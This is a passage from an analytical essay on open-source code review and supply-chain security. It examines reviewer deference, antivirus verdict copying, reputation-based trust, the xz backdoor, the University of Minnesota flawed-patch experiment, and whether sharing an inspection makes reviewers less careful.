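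There is also evidence that reviewers in these projects do not simply follow the first vote. Other researchers found that 15% to 37% of the OpenStack and Qt patches with several scores had both positive and negative ones, which would not happen if every reviewer followed the first vote.

Thongtanunam and Hassan also found a statistically significant association between the share of a patch's reviewers who voted in line with earlier reviewers and how prone the patch was to defects. But the patch's characteristics and the overall amount of reviewing had stronger associations with defects, and they concluded that these voting habits "should not be too concerning" for software quality.

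That is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but less so about malicious code, because an attacker needs only one bad patch to pass, and one patch would barely change an average over 83,750 mostly honest ones. A weak link with defects is also compatible with a cascade, since deferring reviewers in the worked example do no worse than a single reviewer, although their additional approvals are worthless. The Chromium OS finding that the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether they caught a security defect would fit this pattern, though it has several other possible explanations.

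OpenStack developers have disagreed about how useful an approval without a comment is. Rosmaita (2019), in *note to non-core reviewers in all projects*, complained that a +1 without a comment was "completely useless", because it showed only that one more person was in favour of the patch. A colleague disagreed, saying that most core reviewers probably leave no comment with a +2 either. Both remarks fit the model, in which a bare verdict is informative to later reviewers only if they can assume that it reflects the voter's own reading.

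This assumption is sometimes wrong. In *Gaming the Stackalytics stats*, a discussion of reviewers who inflated their activity statistics, Stanley (2016) quoted another developer's observation that people could raise their count by voting +1 on changes that already had a +2 or had already been approved. Stanley had also seen +1 votes on patches whose descriptions clearly said not to merge them, and suspected that some voters wanted to avoid adding to their count of "disagreements". A project that tracks how often its reviewers disagree with others gives them a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the code. Banerjee mentions a related theory by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people imitate others to look competent to whoever rewards them.

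An attacker could exploit this more directly by using a second account to cast the first approval. In the worked example, if later reviewers assumed that approval was honest, they would approve every malicious item that had one, and the detection rate would fall from 70% to zero. Real projects have some protection. OpenStack's guide warns that two +1 votes do not add up to a +2, and core reviewers presumably give little weight to a +1 from a stranger.

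### When the earlier reviewer left a warning

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, ran a controlled experiment on how seeing an earlier reviewer's comments affects code reviewers. They expected a comment about one kind of bug to draw attention to that kind and away from others. Eighty-five developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one of another. Half of the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment that pointed out one of the two matching bugs, and the others saw no comment.

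The comment on the first change was about a method that would fail if another part of the program passed it an empty ("null") value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they expect the calling code to do so. The comment on the second change was about a more familiar kind of bug, where the program returned a wrong result in an unusual case.

| Bug to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
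| First change, same type as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change, other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, same type as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. A comment about an often overlooked kind of bug made reviewers about five times as likely to find another example (the paper's "12 times" is an odds ratio). The size of the effect is uncertain because the result comes from the 38 developers who reviewed the first change, and only two people in one group found the bug. The direction is believable, though, and matches the experiment by Braz and colleagues in which a short security instruction tripled the share of reviewers who found a vulnerability.

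The evidence that the comment did no harm is weaker. Reviewers who saw a comment found the other type of bug slightly less often in both changes. Overall, 27 of 43 (63%) found it with a comment and 30 of 42 (71%) without. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate loss.

Spadini and colleagues concluded that their data gave no reason to keep reviewers from seeing one another's comments. That conclusion is fair for comments like the ones they tested, which were all correct warnings with reasons that the next reviewer could check against the code. No participant saw an approval or a misleading comment. In the terms of the cascade model, the participants received an earlier reviewer's evidence, which should help them. An approval gives reviewers only the verdict and, unlike a warning, encourages them to look no further.

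A direct test would give reviewers a mixture of malicious and harmless changes, show an earlier approval to a random half of them, and compare the detection and false alarm rates. Neither Spadini and colleagues nor Thongtanunam and Hassan did this, so their results can't show how much a visible approval lowers the detection of malicious code. At the time, Spadini and colleagues knew of no study of code review that had examined anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first estimate. The nearest evidence is a 1955 psychology experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, cited by Bikhchandani and colleagues, in which people were more open to influence from others when they were less sure of their own judgement. Reviewers who know little about security, like many in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, may therefore be easy to sway.

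### Antivirus engines that follow one another

Antivirus companies also see each other's verdicts, and experiments have studied this in cases where the correct verdict was known. VirusTotal runs each file that a user submits through dozens of antivirus engines and displays all their verdicts.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, followed 14,423 Windows files for more than a year from the day each first appeared on VirusTotal. They had 65 engines rescan the files daily and recorded every change of verdict. In one group of six engines, any two gave almost identical series of verdicts on 98% of the files. Some of the smaller groups agreed because, for example, two products came from the same company or one used another's engine. Such engines share blind spots, but they are not deferring to each other.

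Zhu and colleagues looked for deference by counting how often one engine changed its verdict on a file within seven days after another had made the same change. A few engines, including those of F-Secure and Comodo, followed many others, but no single engine led all the rest. Engines also sometimes switched to a verdict that another had kept unchanged for a week. This effect was weak overall, but stronger when an engine switched from "harmless" to "malicious" than when it switched back.

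Zhu and colleagues caution that an engine that changes its verdict after another may not have copied it, because two companies may receive the same outside blacklist and one may act on it more slowly. The roles of leader and follower also varied by file type. In a smaller check of 2,071 Android files, several engines that had been followers on Windows files were leaders. They advise researchers to treat strongly correlated engines as redundant votes and give them less weight.

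Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tested copying more directly. *On the way to better testing*, a post on its research blog Securelist, first describes an experiment by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to label it malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files. It labelled ten of them malicious and uploaded all 20 several times over a few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies had flagged the ten falsely labelled files.

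The ten unlabelled files were a sensible control, but Securelist does not report how many engines flagged them. It acknowledges that some detections probably came from engines whose own rules were too aggressive. Kaspersky also had a commercial interest in showing that its rivals copied it. Still, the false label was the only planned difference between the two sets, and it is hard to see why so many companies would have flagged the labelled files without it.

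The head of Dr.Web, a competitor, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). His company sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later about half of all products did, although Dr.Web never had. Nobody had planted a verdict, so the first seven products may have made their own mistakes, but the spread over the following week suggests that other products copied them. This account is one executive's recollection from at least three years later.

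Antivirus companies can save a great deal of work by accepting a competent rival's verdict, since VirusTotal receives more than a million submissions a day, according to a report that Zhu and colleagues cite. Securelist blames the copying on the way magazines compared antivirus products. The testers could not check hundreds of thousands of sample files by hand, so they counted many as malicious because other scanners did. An engine that correctly passed a harmless file the others had flagged would appear to have missed a threat.

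In all these tests, the engines copied detections from one another, so the immediate harm was false alarms. The tests did not examine whether engines also avoid flagging a malicious file because others have cleared it, which would let malware through. But copying makes agreement among engines weaker evidence, whether they flag a file or clear it. If 15 engines flag a file, 14 of them may have copied one company's analysis. People who check VirusTotal's results on Hugging Face before downloading an AI model have the same problem when many engines report nothing wrong.

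## Trusting the contributor instead of the change

Reviewers usually know who wrote a change before they read it. Thongtanunam and Hassan found that reviewers in OpenStack and Qt were more likely to vote for a patch if they had often reviewed the same author's work. An author's record and an earlier approval are both evidence about a change, but reviewers can rely on either instead of reading the code carefully.

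### Why reputation helps, and when it fails

Maintainers don't have time to read all the code they receive, and most people who have contributed good work for years are honest, so it makes sense to spend the most time on newcomers. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 new contributors are attackers. Ninety attack with one of their first few changes, and ten build up a good record first. About one in 10,000 contributors with a good record is an attacker, compared with one in 1,000 newcomers.

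Patient attackers do the same useful work as everybody else, so their 200th good patch is no better evidence of honesty than their first. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of malicious changes from newcomers but, because they read less carefully, only 20% of those from trusted contributors. If 90 of 100 attackers strike as newcomers and 10 wait until they are trusted, 36 of the first group and 8 of the second succeed, 44 in all. If reviewers read everyone's work equally carefully and caught 60%, 40 would succeed, so trusting contributors lets through only four more attacks when most attackers are in a hurry. If all 100 learn to wait, 80 succeed. A trusted contributor may also have the right to merge changes and publish releases, and can then do far more damage than a stranger.

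### Hiding the author's name

Bosu and Carver (2014) studied code review in eight open-source projects and divided the developers into a well-connected core and a periphery. Core developers got a first response sooner and had more of their changes accepted. Peripheral developers waited 2 to 19 times as long for a review to finish, depending on the project. Core developers know the code better and probably write better changes, so these differences do not prove that reviewers were lenient with people they knew.

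A 2019 experiment at Google came closer to isolating the effect of the author's name. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues describe it in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. They gave volunteers a browser extension that hid the author's name from reviewers, and 300 engineers reported on 5,217 reviews done this way. A randomly chosen control group reviewed 1,935 changes with the names visible, and 95 of its members sent in reports.

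Reviewers could often guess who had written a change even when the name was hidden. In ordinary reviews they guessed correctly 77% of the time, mostly from the part of the code involved or the nature of the change. They guessed correctly in only 5% of "readability" reviews, in which Google assigns a random specialist to check that code follows the company's conventions.

Reviewing time rose from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes in the group with hidden names and from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes in the control group. After allowing for differences among reviewers and among changes, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. They judged quality by how often engineers later rolled back (undid) an approved change. Engineers rolled back anonymously reviewed changes no more or less often than changes the same reviewers approved in the two weeks before or after. The odds of a rollback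 rose by about 2% in the control group during the experiment, so the researchers concluded that anonymous review was at least as good.

The experiment provides little evidence about malicious code. The researchers planted none, and a working backdoor gives nobody a reason to roll a change back. The code's authors were also Google employees, whose identities the company knows. The experiment was a weak test even of ordinary quality, because participants identified the author in about 69% of the cases with a usable answer, across both kinds of review. If anonymity helped only when participants couldn't identify the author, a 10% improvement in those reviews would appear as about 3% overall.

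Of 198 reviewers who answered a question about the main benefit of hiding authors' names, 65 said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they could not rely on who the author was, while 71 had noticed no benefit. One reviewer admitted to being more willing to approve changes from trusted people "even if I don't fully understand the content of the change".

Reviewers could also press a button to reveal the author's name, and did so in fewer than 1% of reviews. Some needed to know whether the author had permission to make the change. In one case, the author was adding themselves to the list of people who own a piece of code, which the reviewer could hardly judge without knowing who the author was. The most damaging decision in the xz case was also about who should be given control.

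### The xz backdoor

The program xz compresses files, and many Linux systems include its library, liblzma. Some Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely, so that it loaded liblzma. A backdoor in this small library could therefore give an attacker control of servers. Lasse Collin maintained xz without pay and largely alone.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch on 29 October 2021, adding a settings file for text editors. More patches followed that still look harmless, so a reviewer had nothing to object to.

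The same person's first suspicious change went to a different project in November 2021: libarchive, a library for reading and writing archive files. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) report in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that libarchive accepted the change without anyone noticing that it replaced a safe printing function with a less secure one. As a result, libarchive's error messages could contain control characters, which can interfere with a user's terminal. Anyone reading the change could see that it replaced "safe_fprintf" with "fprintf".

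Solar Designer (2024), on the oss-security mailing list, considered the change minor and of no use for a large-scale attack. He guessed that it might have been an early test of whether the project would accept patches that weakened security. Trust earned at xz cannot explain why the change was accepted, because Jia Tan had sent xz a first patch only weeks before. The reviewers probably assumed good faith or saw no danger in the change. Maste (2024) removed it in *libarchive remove potential backdoor.patch* on 29 March 2024, the day the xz backdoor became public. The project then began reviewing everything else the Jia Tan account had contributed.

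#### Pressure on the maintainer

In April 2022 somebody called Jigar Kumar complained on the xz mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long. Collin had already accepted four others. A second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked in May whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might have "a bigger role in the future". Kumar replied in June that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathised and suggested he hand some of the work to somebody else. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

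Everyone on the list could read these messages and could have noticed that the people complaining had no visible history with the project. But new names are normal on a public mailing list. Investigators later found no trace of many of the addresses anywhere else online. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, counted eight new people on the list during this phase, six of whom were active only then, and could not establish links between the accounts. Only Collin, the sole maintainer, had the authority to refuse Jia Tan a larger role, and the campaign was aimed at him.

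By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes directly, and built the project's releases from March 2023. According to Przymus and Durieux, most of the account's contributions were documentation and translations rather than code. Such work earns credit and attracts little scrutiny. Some of the account's contributions came from tools that find typing errors, and the translations probably came from automatic translation or other projects.

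Collin checked whether the code in these changes was correct and well written, and most of it was. His later notes on the website of Tukaani, the group of projects that includes xz, record that he fixed a memory leak, simplified awkward code and reversed one change he disliked. In at least two cases he objected to an addition but eventually gave in because Jia Tan kept insisting.

#### Approval on another project's word

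Jia Tan's position at xz also brought influence outside the project. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Jia Tan became xz's main contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual input. In June someone called Hans Jansen contributed code that used a mechanism known as ifunc to let xz select the fastest version of a function at startup. Collin reworked the code, and Jia Tan merged it. The backdoor later relied on ifunc, but improving speed was a legitimate reason to add it.

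In July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to turn the mechanism off during testing, saying it was incompatible with a tool that detects memory errors. According to Lins and colleagues, an automatic check labelled the request "ready to merge" because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz and had a history of contributions. A reviewer quickly approved it. A Google security engineer later explained that each project decides which of its parts OSS-Fuzz tests. Google could have objected, but it was relying on the xz project's judgement of Jia Tan, which in practice meant Collin's.

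#### The source and the release

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor to the public source code, hidden in files that looked like test data. Compression software needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and xz had long included a note that many of its test files were made by hand and had no source code. A reviewer could see that new files had been added but could not read them. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, remarked that no test in version 5.6.0 used the files, but according to the notes at Tukaani, the test script automatically tries to decompress every file in the folder, so the way the files were used also revealed little.

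The files did nothing by themselves. The instructions that extracted the backdoor were in a build script, which tells a computer how to turn source code into a working program. Jia Tan put the altered script into the archive for version 5.6.0, published on 24 February. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both bad releases and that the extraction instructions were never in the public repository. Reviewers who read every public change perfectly would still have missed them.

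The people who packaged xz for Linux distributions downloaded the release archive, so they had the altered script. An extra file was not suspicious, because release archives normally contain build scripts that the public source does not. To notice the alteration, they would have had to compare the script with the standard version. Comparing a release with its source is a separate check from code review.

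Another act of sabotage was visible in a build file. In late February, an extra full stop there switched off the detection of Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. Collin is listed as the committer, and the timeline suggests that he probably missed the full stop.

On 4 March users of Red Hat's distributions began to see memory errors caused by the backdoor, but the obvious person to ask about them was Jia Tan, a maintainer of xz. Jia Tan published a misleading fix and then replaced the two test files, saying that the originals contained random data from one machine and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out on 9 March with a new backdoor. On 25 March Hans Jansen returned to ask Debian, a large Linux distribution, to adopt that version. Other accounts with no history supported him, and Debian adopted it two days later.

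#### Slow logins

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the fault in xz after noticing that logins on his Debian system used an unusual amount of processing power. He had not been reviewing xz. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund had also seen the memory errors, and he traced both problems to liblzma. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but the fault was in the official releases. He notified Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. His evidence came from running the program, so it did not depend on the author's reputation.

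The malicious versions had by then reached several Linux distributions, including Fedora, Debian, openSUSE and Arch Linux, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. Most of the affected distributions included them only in pre-releases, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case where anyone used the backdoor.

Collin then had to reread everything Jia Tan had contributed, and he confirmed eight malicious commits. Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits from the project's history. In hindsight, honest changes also looked suspicious. Outsiders had flagged one commit because of its time zone, but Jia Tan had recorded it in Collin's name by agreement. Others speculated about a shortened security policy, which had seemed a reasonable simplification to Collin.

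### The University of Minnesota's flawed patches

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux maintainers would notice deliberately flawed patches. Using invented names, they sent a handful of small patches that fixed minor problems but also created the conditions for a vulnerability. They called these "hypocrite commits". They said they warned a maintainer as soon as a patch was approved, and none of the flawed patches entered the kernel.

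The experiment used only a handful of patches, too few to estimate a detection rate. Its invented contributors also had no record, so it tested how maintainers treat strangers, whereas an attacker like Jia Tan would have had years of accepted work.

The maintainers had not agreed to take part. Many objected that the researchers had wasted volunteers' time and would have put users at risk if a warning had come too late. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying the review process, not the people in it. The university's ethics board agreed that this was not research on human subjects, but the researchers asked it only after sending the patches. The distinction between the process and the people is hard to accept, since the process consists of people reading email and deciding whom to believe.

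The dispute became public in April 2021, when another member of the same group sent patches that maintainers considered useless or wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

Kernel developers then reread 435 earlier changes from people at the university. Most were correct, but 39, or 9%, needed fixing. These were honest mistakes that review had missed, because the deliberately flawed patches had come from webmail accounts under false names. Suspicion nevertheless fell on the developers who had used their university addresses. As with xz, losing trust in one source created a lot of work for people who had done nothing wrong.

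### Attacks under somebody else's name

Instead of spending years earning trust, an attacker can try to pose as someone who already has it. In March 2021, two malicious changes appeared on the server of the PHP project, which makes a programming language used by many websites. One carried the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created PHP, and the other carried the name of Nikita Popov, one of its leading developers. The changes could have let a visitor run code on a website by sending the code with a particular keyword. The first change was labeled as a correction of a typing error.

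Other PHP developers read the changes after they appeared and asked what the new lines were for. The project removed the changes within hours, before any release included them. Famous names did not help the attacker much, because the code plainly did more than fix a typo, and Lerdorf and Popov could say they had not written it.

An automatic comparison of source code detected the 2003 attack on Linux. Somebody had broken into a server that held a copy of the kernel's source code and added two lines disguised as a routine error check. Because the lines had one equals sign where a real check needs two, they would have given administrator rights to any program that made a certain unusual request. The official source was in a different system, and software that compared the two found a change in the copy that was not in the original. The comparison did not depend on anybody understanding the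 code, so it worked even though the disguise might have fooled a reader.

Lins and colleagues write that only the real maintainer can detect a change made with stolen credentials. The PHP developers did catch a malicious change by reading it, but it was unusually blatant. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a hardware key, makes accounts harder to steal, and digital signatures make changes harder to forge. Neither measure would have stopped the xz attack. Jia Tan's account and signatures were genuine, so there was no impersonated maintainer who could disown the changes.

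### Distrust every change, or check the contributor?

Since the xz attack, people who defend software have disagreed about what should replace trust in the contributor. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* summarises a meeting where 18 practitioners from 17 companies discussed the question. Some assumed that any change might be hostile. One proposed that several people should check each change, so that an attacker could not succeed by winning over a single maintainer. Another argued that reviewers should look at everything a contributor has done over time.

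That last suggestion might work against a careless attacker, but Jia Tan's history looked like an enthusiastic volunteer's. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that the warning signs they found, such as spending a lot of time on a project, are often indistinguishable from honest commitment. They propose crediting automated corrections to the tool instead of the person who ran it. This would at least make a good record take more effort to build, which matters more now that language models can produce plausible contributions.

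US government staff had a similar argument four months after the industry meeting. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes the discussion, which involved 12 people from six agencies. Some favoured distrusting all open-source contributions by default, and said that certain organisations already check every maintainer's identity. They worried about foreign influence and about attackers who run several false accounts. Others thought partial trust was more realistic. Users of open-source software can see the work but often don't know who did it, while customers of a software company know who the supplier is but can't see how the supplier works. One participant said that nobody was really reviewing open-source code, so somebody needed to examine either the contributor or the contribution.

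If reviewers treat every change as hostile, it does not matter who the attacker is or how long they have waited. But this takes time that volunteers like Collin do not have. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,020 commits in the xz data would take 510 hours, or almost thirteen 40-hour weeks. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have been difficult at xz, where the only other active maintainer was the attacker. It also would not have covered the altered script in the release archive unless the second person checked that too.

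Deeper checks would also make newcomers wait longer for review. In the projects Bosu and Carver studied, peripheral developers already waited much longer than core developers. Przymus and Durieux warn that too much scrutiny can drive away useful contributors. If those contributors leave, the remaining maintainers have even more to do, and an offer of help like Jia Tan's becomes harder to refuse.

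Identity checks take less time per change. Debian's package maintainers already meet in person and inspect one another's identity documents before they accept a new member's digital key. Lins and colleagues suggest that a project could ask for similar proof, perhaps through the European Union's digital identity system, whenever it promotes a contributor to maintainer. They also note that an attacker can steal an identity or pay a real person to lend one, and that developers of privacy tools may face reprisals if a hostile government learns who they are. Knowing a contributor's name also doesn't show whether a change is safe.

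Checks based on who people are can also be unfair to honest contributors. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that how much reviewers at Google resisted a change varied with all four characteristics of its author. They estimated that this took up more than 1,000 additional engineer hours a day. If open-source projects treated nationality as a reason for suspicion, as concern about foreign influence might encourage, many harmless contributors would face additional obstacles, while a well-funded attacker could recruit somebody of a trusted nationality.

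Asking for identification only when a contributor is promoted seems the better compromise, because people could still send a first patch anonymously and only the few who gain control over releases would be affected. This would have forced Jia Tan to produce a real or convincingly false identity in 2022. Somebody would still have to read that person's changes afterwards. Lins and colleagues recommend paying maintainers properly, which would give them time for this work and make them more expensive to bribe.

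## Assuming that somebody else has checked

Reviewers can become less careful just because they believe others are checking, even without evidence such as a colleague's approval or a known author's name. If ten maintainers receive the same change, each may leave it to the other nine, although none of them has given a verdict.

Each person makes less effort when several people share a duty, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A related term, social loafing, means working less hard in a team than alone. Loafing tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a teammate performs well, and when team members duplicate one another's work, as a second reviewer does by design.

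### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people search less carefully when they share an inspection with a robot. Forty-two students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Each image was blurry except for a small square around the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long the student took.

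Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had scripted the marks. In the first 240 images the marks covered all 72 defects, but in the last 80 they left out five of 24. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85%), while those working after the robot found 3.3 (66%).

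Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and took about the same time. They also gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried and whether they felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students in the robot's team kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered. If so, the time a reviewer spends on a change is a poor measure of how carefully they read it.

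The result is fragile because the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Loafing is also only one possible explanation. The robot had judged any unmarked board to be fine, and the students may have deferred to that judgment. The low-prevalence effect could also account for some of the difference, because the students working with the robot had gone through 240 images without seeing a defect it had missed, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout.

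Code review also differs from the students' task. They needed 11 to 19 seconds per image to look for three kinds of visible damage that nobody had tried to hide, while a code reviewer has to work out what a change does. The experiment is a reason to suspect that shared inspection makes people less attentive, but it cannot show how much malicious code reviewers would miss as a result.

### Hiding the partner's marks

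A later pair of experiments comes closer to separating the two effects. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. At least in the first experiment, they also believed that only the team's combined result counted. In that experiment, second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. In the other experiment, they saw marks from a scripted partner who found every E in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the rest.

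| Inspector | Targets found, partner's marks hidden | Targets found in the last quarter, marks visible until then |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First of two | 50% | 44% |
| Second of two | 46% | 34% |
| Two inspectors combined | 71% | 67% |

Cymek found no sign of loafing when the marks were hidden. Team members searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone, and found slightly more targets, though the difference could be due to chance. Teams found 71% of the targets. Two people working alone would together have found about 65% if their misses were unrelated, so the result shows no loss from sharing the task.

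When marks were visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either group. The second inspectors' detection rate was not significantly lower than anyone else's, but each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop.

These results count against the simplest version of the theory, in which merely knowing that somebody else will check makes people careless. However, everyone in the experiment had a personal assignment and nothing else to do. Cymek also describes studies in which people verifying the decisions of an automated chemical plant checked less often in pairs than alone. In one study, the two people together checked no more than a single person did. In another set of experiments, participants had three tasks at once.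 Second inspectors checked far less when they could see a reliable partner's results, but showed no loafing when they could not. Most code reviewers also have other work waiting, and heavy workloads may make loafing worse, though these experiments differed in other ways too.

Loafing would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a second reader. If one person working alone has a detection rate of p, then n people with unrelated misses do better than that person as long as each one's rate stays above

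1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

If one careful reviewer has a 60% chance of catching malicious content, two independent reviewers do worse as a group only if each one's chance falls below about 37%, and three only if each one's chance falls below about 26%. The greater danger is that nobody reads the change at all, which can easily happen when no particular person is assigned to review it.

### Naming one reviewer

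At Meta, a programmer can send a code change to a whole team for review instead of a particular person. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* that these changes waited longer because everyone on the team expected somebody else to respond. In spring 2023 they ran a randomized test with 12,500 programmers in two equal groups. When a programmer in one group named only a team, the software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. Time in review, which includes waiting for a reviewer, fell by 11.6%.

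Because authors were chosen at random to get a named reviewer, this is good evidence that assigning a review only to a team causes delay. But Rigby and colleagues did not report whether reviewers found more bugs, and they planted no malicious changes. Reviewers spent about as much time on each change as before, so they do not seem to have rushed. They may still have been less thorough, since the students who inspected circuit boards after the robot took as long as the others but found fewer defects.

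Meta's method of choosing the reviewer could have a drawback for security. The ranking relies heavily on how well a reviewer knows the author. The most informative of its eight inputs was the time the reviewer had spent looking at that author's changes in the past 90 days. A named reviewer may respond sooner, but may also be more likely to approve a familiar author's work, as in OpenStack and Qt.

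Group requests look better at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and also uses both kinds of request. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa et al., 2026) analysed 66,318 changes to Firefox, of which a third had gone only to a group and 63% only to named individuals. Reviewers accepted both about equally fast, after adjustment for the size of the change, the author's experience and other factors. Changes sent to groups were less likely to cause a regression, a bug that breaks something that used to work. The odds were 30% lower, which would mean a risk of about 19% instead of the average 25.6%.

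Changes sent to a group and changes sent to chosen reviewers both received 1.16 completed reviews on average, so the groups did not supply more readers. Kucera and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for a group request know the code better than the reviewers authors pick, but they could not test this. Because authors chose which kind of request to make, differences between teams may also explain the result.

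The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Meta compared a team alone with a team plus one named person. At Mozilla, the alternative to a group was often a reviewer the author had chosen, who might be busy. Some Mozilla teams also delete the group request once a member takes on the review, which makes it clear who is responsible.

Regressions, like the rollbacks at Google, are weak evidence about malicious code. Letting reviewers volunteer could even help an attacker, because an accomplice in the group could offer to review the change. A malicious author who is allowed to choose the reviewer can likewise pick somebody lenient.

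### More reviewers and more flaws

If reviewers rely on one another, adding more of them should bring little benefit. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) looked for this pattern in 2,881 open-source projects on GitHub. A change counted as unreviewed if its author merged it and nobody commented. Among projects of similar size, age, popularity and activity, ten more unreviewed changes were associated with 1.7% more reported security problems. The median number of people who commented on a change was not significantly related to security problems.

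This suggests that having a reviewer matters more than having several, but the evidence is limited. At least three-quarters of the projects had a median of zero or one commenter, so the data contained little information about the effect of a third or fourth. Thompson also used machine learning to estimate the number of security problems, because nobody could read all 464,280 reports. In tests, the estimates of the share of reports that concerned security were off by an average of four percentage points, while the share itself was only about 4.5%. Random errors like these are more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one, so they weaken the finding about commenters more than the one about unreviewed changes.

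Andrew Meneely's research found that files handled by more people can be more likely to have vulnerabilities. His *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* reports that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability after release. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) studied reviewers, using data from the Chromium browser. According to Thompson's summary, vulnerable files had gone through more reviews with more reviewers, but fewer of the participants had security experience. Thompson mentions "bystander apathy" as a possible explanation.

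A simpler explanation is that important and complicated files need more changes, and each change can introduce a flaw and also gives people another occasion to review the file. Suppose that 2% of changes contain a vulnerability and each reviewer independently catches 60% of them. One file receives 10 changes with one reviewer each, and another receives 100 changes with two reviewers each. On average, 0.08 vulnerabilities get into the first file (10 × 0.02 × 0.4) and 0.32 into the second (100 × 0.02 × 0.16). The second file ends up with four times as many, even though its reviewers miss only 16% of vulnerabilities, compared with 40% for the first.

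Maintainers may also ask for more reviewers because a change looks risky, which could hide any benefit of the extra review. The same problem affects the Chromium OS and Firefox data, in which the number of reviewers had no significant relationship with regressions. None of these studies can show that a second reviewer is useless. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign different numbers of reviewers to similar changes.

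### Updates that nobody reviewed

Everyone who uses a dependency could read each update before installing it. If any one of them does, they all benefit, so each has a reason to leave the reading to the others. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose that checking an update costs each user c, that each loses b if nobody checks, and that one check is enough to catch any problem. A lone user will check whenever c is less than b. Now suppose there are n users who cannot coordinate, and each skips the check with probability q. A user who skips it suffers the loss only if all the others skip it too, so the expected loss is b × q^(n−1). Users have no reason to change their behaviour when this equals c. The probability that nobody checks is then

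q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If a check costs a fifth of the possible loss, the chance that nobody checks is 4% with two users, 13% with five and 17% with ten. In this model, adding users makes it less likely that anybody checks the update, contrary to the "enough eyeballs" argument. Real users differ, and a large company may have so much to lose that it checks whatever the others do.

Users might hope that a dependency's maintainers have reviewed its code. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined recent updates to the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, the sites developers download packages from. For each update, they calculated the share of changed lines that somebody other than the author had reviewed. They collected most of the data at the end of 2021.

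| Registry | Median share of changes reviewed | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
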